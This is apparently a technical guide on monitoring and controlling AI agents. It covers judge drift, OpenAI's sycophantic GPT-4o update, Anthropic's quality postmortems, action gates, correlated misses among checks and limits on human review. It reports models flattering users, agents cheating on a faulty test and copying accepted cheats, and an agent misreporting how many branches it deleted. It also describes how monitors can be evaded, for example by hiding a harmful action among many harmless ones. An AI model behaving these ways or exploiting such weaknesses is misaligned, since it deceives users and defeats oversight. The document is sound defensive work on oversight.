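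A long healthy period makes this test slower. After 1,000 responses at 90%, the stake would typically be about 0.014, and it would have to recover before the test could raise an alarm. Restarting the test every month solves this, but each month then has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

Testing several task types requires a higher threshold for each test. Li monitored five quality criteria for each of six topics, which made 30 tests, and allowed a total false alarm probability of 10%, so each test had to reach 30/0.10 = 300 to raise an alarm. An engineer who also wants a range for the current quality can use a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a series of intervals that remain valid whenever monitoring stops.

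### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

None of these tests shows whether a falling score comes from the agent or from the judge. The judge's scores may shift because a supplier updates its model or a colleague rewords its prompt. To separate the two causes, a company can keep a fixed set of old responses with human labels and have the current judge periodically regrade them. Because the responses stay the same, any lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

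Suppose the judge accepts 90% of new responses and 84% of the old set in March. The table shows three possible results for April.

| New responses accepted | Old responses accepted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 84% | The agent got worse, or users' requests changed |
| 87% | 81% | The judge became stricter |
| 90% | 87% | The judge became more lenient and is hiding a decline |

Without the old set, nobody would investigate the third case. A three-point change in a set of 200 is only six responses, so the company should also have the same judge grade the set twice to see how much the scores vary.

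Li automated this comparison with two sequential tests, one for new responses and one for the old set. If the test on the old set raises an alarm first, or soon after the test on new responses does, the system attributes the change to the judge. In one experiment, a slightly more lenient model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge partway through. With 200 old responses and one of them regraded for every five new responses, the system detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 old responses and one regraded for every twenty new responses, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

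A set that is too small can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li made the judge artificially harsher, the smaller set showed the change so slowly that the system wrongly attributed it to the agent in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. With the larger set, the system reached the right verdict in all 60.

The average score can hide how a new version of a judge differs from the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient but ranked the proposals in much the same order, so a company could mostly correct for the change by adjusting the scores. The new Mistral Small was also more lenient on average, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no adjustment could make it useful. If a new version ranks responses differently, the company has to regrade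 its earlier responses with the new judge before it can compare quality between months.

Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 judge calls are enough to distinguish these cases. The old set has to resemble the responses the judge now grades, because the Mistral judge failed on proposals but still worked on code reviews.

Replacing a human grader has the same effect. In the study by Zhang and Esposito, one reviewer graded the interviewing agent alone until a second, stricter one joined in May. Both graded interviews from the same batches, where the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower, so the researchers could correct for the difference in strictness. After this correction, the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation between March and August, although the raw average hardly moved in the months after the second reviewer joined. Support tickets were consistent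 with the corrected trend, with complaints about interviews falling about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The best-known failure of this kind of monitoring came on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. More data would not have prevented this failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

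The model's scores on prepared tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, and their ratings and behaviour, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it decided to trust the users' positive response over the testers' impressions.

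Those signals were part of the problem. The update's training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to approve it. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much users liked the update, but it would not have revealed that they liked it for bad reasons. Using a rubric to check whether the model had agreed with a false or harmful claim might have revealed this.

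OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the fault was clear. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behavioural faults even when user trials look good.

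### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

At Anthropic, users noticed a decline that the company's own tests did not detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English responses, or obvious errors into code.
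- From about the same time, a fault in a compiler sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next word.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected repeatedly, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server.

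The early stage was hard to detect. Even if every affected response had been unacceptable, a normal rate of 90% acceptable responses would have fallen only to about 89.3%. By the sample-size formula, detecting that drop would have taken roughly 28,000 graded responses in each period. On the same assumption, about 100 per period would have been enough when 16% of responses were affected. Comparing servers with each other would have required far fewer responses from the start, because the faults were concentrated on one group of servers.

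Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely changed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

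A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three deliberate changes, all meant to make the product faster or its output shorter:

| Change | Introduced | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | Users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | A bug repeated the deletion every turn, so the agent became forgetful | April 10 |
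| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | Coding quality fell | April 20 |

In Anthropic's tests, the first change gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company wrongly expected users to prefer the shorter waits. The second was a bug that got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

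Weeks of internal testing had not caught the third fault. When Anthropic later removed the lines of the standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, it equals the drop in the earlier example, which takes 1,770 graded responses per period to detect reliably. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because an unrelated internal experiment had made the second fault harder to reproduce.

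## Combining the checks

A company that combines plan critics, action gates, trajectory review and response-quality monitoring has to decide which cases each check handles and how many are sent to a person.

### Where to place each check

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can undo the damage:

- Block before execution if the harm would be irreversible and its probability is above the blocking threshold, which falls as the possible loss grows.
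- Review afterwards if someone could still undo the harm by the time the review finds it.
- Sample if the question is how good the responses are on average.

It is easy to misjudge which actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. Deleting a branch from a private server can meet all three if a program saves the branch first.

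If a copy is saved first, an action that would otherwise need blocking may need only a later review. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, requires such a copy before any destructive action. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems, because restoring a local copy cannot undo something like a published message.

Restoring a copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, putting back an agent's original file erased changes somebody else had made since. In another test, Git's documented way to undo a commit did not restore a merge that had been in progress. Developers should test the recovery procedure before they rely on it.

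Whether a call is reversible can depend on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web address is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could send it out as part of the address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see when different gates would have required approval. A gate that tracked what the agent had already read would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action. A gate that only separated reading from writing would have done so in 18 of them. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the first gate would have required approval only nine more times than the second.

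Applied to the branch task, the rule gives these placements:

| Action or question | Can someone undo it? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| List the branches | Nothing to undo | Later review, for waste only |
| Delete local branches that the server still has | Yes | Later review |
| Delete server branches after saving copies | Usually | Later review, before the copies expire |
| Delete server branches without copies | Perhaps not | Action gate |
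| Send source code to another company | No | Action gate, then a person |
| Are reports on deleted branches usually accurate? | Does not apply | Random sample |

Waghmare and Sufi's software treats a call as irreversible when nobody knows whether it can be reversed. This default is sensible because the labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the software's ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 stayed the same.

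### The branch task from start to finish

In this invented example, a company combines parts that earlier sections describe, starting with a limit on access. Anthropic points out that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases, and it uses isolated environments and network restrictions to limit the damage. In the example, the agent's login cannot delete server branches directly, so the agent has to use a tool that first saves a copy of each branch and keeps it for 30 days. The company still puts a gate on this tool, because restoring a branch would interrupt whoever was using it.

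| Check | What it receives | What it can do | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan critic | The request, tool descriptions and plan | Return the plan twice, then stop and ask the user | Each plan and each objection |
| Action gate | The user's messages, the tool calls and facts looked up on the server | Block a call, or stop the run after three blocks in a row | Each verdict, its reason and the model version |
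| Trajectory review | The whole record and the state of the server | Restore branches, correct the report or alert a person | Separate labels for safety, efficiency and helpfulness |
| Response-quality monitoring | A random sample of finished runs | Alert an engineer | The share of acceptable responses for each type of task |

The user writes "clean up old branches", and the agent plans to delete them locally and from the server. A code rule rejects the plan because it includes a server deletion without asking the user first. An LLM critic also flags that the plan does not define "old". The agent asks about both points, and the user replies that "old" means unchanged for 90 days, that the server copies can go too, and that the agent must leave colleagues' current work alone. This reply gives the gate a written limit to apply.

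The agent lists the branches five times, and the gate allows every listing. The gate also allows the local deletions because the server still has copies.

Next, the agent proposes deleting twelve branches from the server, using a list it made from outdated local data. The gate's program looks up the latest change to each branch and finds that a colleague added work to one yesterday. The gate blocks the call and identifies the branch. The agent removes that branch from the list, the gate allows the new call, and the tool saves and deletes the other eleven.

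The agent then tells the user that it deleted nine branches from the server. Trajectory review starts when the run ends. A script finds eleven deletions and four unnecessary listings in the record, and an LLM judge confirms that the user had permitted the deletions. The run's labels are "safe", "wasteful" and "inaccurate report". The system sends the user the correct number.

That Friday, the weekly sample includes the run, and the grader marks the original report unacceptable. One wrong count does not trigger an alert, but if wrong counts become more common, an engineer gets the examples.

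The user has answered one question and read one correction, and nobody at the company has had to look at the run. If the review had found a deletion outside the user's limits, the system would have restored the branch and alerted a member of staff.

An arrangement like this can also prevent harm without getting much done. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer service agents in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it is a good reason to measure how often the whole arrangement completes tasks safely and correctly, as well as the share of bad calls the gate blocks.

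### How much harm gets through

Suppose that 100 runs would cause harm if nothing stopped them. The plan critic catches 40% of them, the action gate 83% and trajectory review 80%. The gate's rate is the one Anthropic first reported for overeager actions, and the other two are invented. If the checks miss cases independently, the number that gets past all three is

100 × 0.60 × 0.17 × 0.20 ≈ 2

Now suppose that every check misses the same ten cases, perhaps because each relies on a model that interprets "clean up" as permission to delete. The critic still catches 40 cases, the gate 83 and the review 80, but all of these come from the other 90. If the checks miss those 90 independently, the number that gets through is

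10 + 90 × (50/90) × (7/90) × (10/90) ≈ 10.4

Five times as much harm goes undetected, although no check's own catch rate has changed. The table shows what happens to the 100 cases.

| | Independent misses | Ten shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| The plan critic prevents | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| The action gate prevents | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| Trajectory review finds afterwards | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Nobody detects | 2.0 | 10.4 |

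If the three checks miss independently of each other, together they detect 98 of the 100 cases but prevent only about 90. The review finds the other eight after they have caused damage, only some of which can be undone.

The review also becomes much less useful when the checks tend to miss the same cases. About 14 harmful runs then get past the critic and the gate, and the review catches 3.5 of them, or 25%. A developer who had tested the review on all 100 cases would expect it to catch 80%. Developers need to test a later check on the cases that earlier checks miss to learn how much it adds.

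### Making the misses less alike

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and several LLM judges as gates on 560 agent actions that should be blocked, and measured how often they missed the same actions. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together, they let 1.3% through, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But 5.2% got past both of two judges that each missed 10.5%, compared with the 1.1% that independence predicts.

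Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of cases that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. In the example with three checks, g is (0.60 × 0.17 × 0.20)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27. If the checks miss cases independently, n is 3, but ten shared misses reduce it to about 1.7. In Yang's data, the rules and one judge together were equivalent to about two independent checks, while two judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.6.

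Using judges from different companies helped little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same with nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would make this happen less than once in 1,000 items. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth

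k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. Relating sentences is a different task from reviewing agents, but Yang's judges had the same problem with agent actions.

Code rules help a judge only where they cover the danger. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set about cloud services, which they were not written to cover. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rules' overall misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The experiment included no attempts to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could word a command to avoid them all.

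Checks that receive different inputs should also be less likely to miss the same problems. Anthropic's gate never receives the agent's reasoning, so a separate monitor that reads that reasoning could catch a stated plan to evade a restriction, even if each action looks harmless. In the branch task, the server lookup supplies a fact that neither the user's messages nor the agent's record contains. Yang's gates all received the same text, so the experiment does not show how much different inputs would help.

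### A daily budget for human review

Automated checks can flag more cases than people have time to read. Suppose a company's agent completes 2,000 runs a day, and four of them include harmful actions that got past the gate. If the review catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags about 103 runs a day, but the staff can carefully read only 60.

The company could lower the number of flags by using code to pick out runs that contain an irreversible or outward action and reviewing only those. If there are 400 such runs and they include all four harmful ones, the review flags about 23. The daily budget might then be 15 requests for approval, 25 flagged runs and 20 runs chosen at random.

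The system also needs a rule for when the review queue is full. An action waiting for approval should stay blocked. Finished runs can wait, but reviewers should start with the most damaging ones and give priority to those whose saved copies will soon expire. Letting excess cases through automatically would defeat the purpose of escalation. One of Yang's judges escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviewers would have stopped all 47, but 9.8% if all 47 went through unreviewed.

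Reading more cases can even make people less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a capacity C and then gets tired. After ℓ cases, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, this reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions falls to half by the 50th case and is a fifth from the 65th onward. When the guard sent all 125 test actions to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test people. It is still plausible, because Anthropic's paid testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

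An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, hiding it among just 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that escalated nearly everything. A guard that escalated about a quarter of the harmless actions did not tire the reviewer, and the attack failed.

The amount of human review needed also depends on how well a system separates doubtful cases from easy ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

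A company may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a reflex long before any failure reveals it. The company can test for this by adding a few known harmful cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Using later review to test the earlier checks

When trajectory review finds a harmful action, the gate has already allowed it, and the plan critic could often have prevented it. The company can use the recorded verdicts to find out whether each check lacked a fact, misinterpreted the user's permission or never ran.

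But comparing automated checks with each other cannot reveal what they all miss. Suppose the gate and the review both grade the 100 harmful cases from the earlier example, without anyone knowing the total. The gate flags 83 and the review flags 80. A method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total by multiplying these two numbers and dividing by the number of cases that both flag. If the checks miss cases independently, both flag 66.4 cases on average, and the estimate is 83 × 80/66.4 = 100. If they share ten misses and the rest are independent, both flag about 74, and the estimate is only 90 because it leaves out the ten shared misses.

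People can find these cases by reading runs that passed every check, but this is slow because the cases are rare. If two of the company's 2,000 daily runs contain undetected harm, reading 20 random runs a day uncovers one about every 50 days. If all the harm is in the 400 runs with irreversible or outward actions, choosing the 20 at random from that group uncovers one about every ten days.

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval by reviewing Claude Code sessions after they had run. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety pipeline, and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found unrequested harm rated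 7 or higher in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

This result agrees with the study of paid testers and comes from real work, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Users who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier, which would raise their rate of harm even if both modes were equally good. The grading model may also share blind spots with auto mode's classifier, in which case auto mode's figure would omit harm that both models missed. Harm that a person approved is less likely to fall within those blind spots.

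The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the pipeline had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have appeared in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have had the higher rate instead. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions. A fairer test would randomly assign users to a mode for a few weeks and grade a random sample of sessions from each group.

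### Testing the checks themselves

Developers can turn a missed case into a permanent test. They save the record up to the harmful call, run the check on it and confirm that the check now blocks the call. They should also add a harmless version, so that they do not fix the miss by blocking everything similar. OpenAI built evaluations this way from incidents involving its long-running model.

If developers adjust a check until it passes every saved case, those cases no longer show how well it will work on new ones. A company can set aside some of the cases the check missed for a later retest, as Apollo Research did with some of its attacks on auto mode.

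Each blocking rule also needs a regular test with a plan that it must reject. A rule against unapproved server deletions could stop working without anyone noticing if a developer renames the delete tool. A daily test would submit a plan that deletes server branches without asking for approval, and raise an alarm if the plan passes. It would also submit the same plan with a request for approval before the deletion, which the rule should allow. Without this second plan, a broken rule that blocks everything would look perfect, as Claude Code's checker nearly did when its new model refused to answer.

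A code rule should pass this test every time, but an LLM judge may not. If a judge normally catches a particular bad plan nine times out of ten, one miss is unremarkable, but three misses in five attempts would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Daily tests can also reveal that a supplier has changed the model. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of judgments, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name stored with each response. Versions can differ a lot in how many harmful actions they miss. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, a difference Yang attributes mostly to the version. The gate in the branch example therefore records the model version with every verdict.

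### When more reviewers do not help

Adding reviewers can also fail because none of them takes responsibility for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

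Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Claude Mythos Preview, but only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers tried having a separate reviewer check each programmer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it.

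Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the safety gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or to fix a danger they found outside their own part. Across five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association based on a model's reading of the transcripts, and it was much weaker in a second task, building a news recommender. All the models were from Anthropic.

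These reviewers were members of the team, not outside monitors, so the result does not show that a plan critic, a gate and a later review would neglect problems in the same way. But it is a reason to make one check responsible for the final result. In the branch example, that check is trajectory review, which compares the server's state with the user's request and has the authority to restore branches.

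Delegation can also hide who gave permission. When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original request is still available, and checks the second agent's actions when the work comes back.

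Even a reviewer that catches nearly everything may not stop bad behaviour from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. In the experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

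Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But each cheat stayed in the shared record, where the next agent saw a working example it could copy. Of those 172 next agents, 59 (34%) also cheated, even though the cheats they saw were almost always marked as rejected.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents copied it when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

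Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation after a cheat may be worthwhile. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

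### What people still have to review

Users still have to clarify what only they know, such as what "old" means in the branch task. People should also approve the few actions that could do serious, irreversible damage, such as changes to a live customer database. Approval is useful only if the reviewer has the time and evidence to judge the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. For the server deletion, a useful approval request would list each branch, the date and author of its last change, whether a copy exists, and the words in which the user gave permission.

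People have to label the random samples that reveal errors the checks miss in common, and decide how much harm and delay the company will accept. A model can suggest a threshold for blocking actions, but the right threshold depends on how much harm a lost branch or a leaked file would do, and the people who would be harmed should have a say in it.
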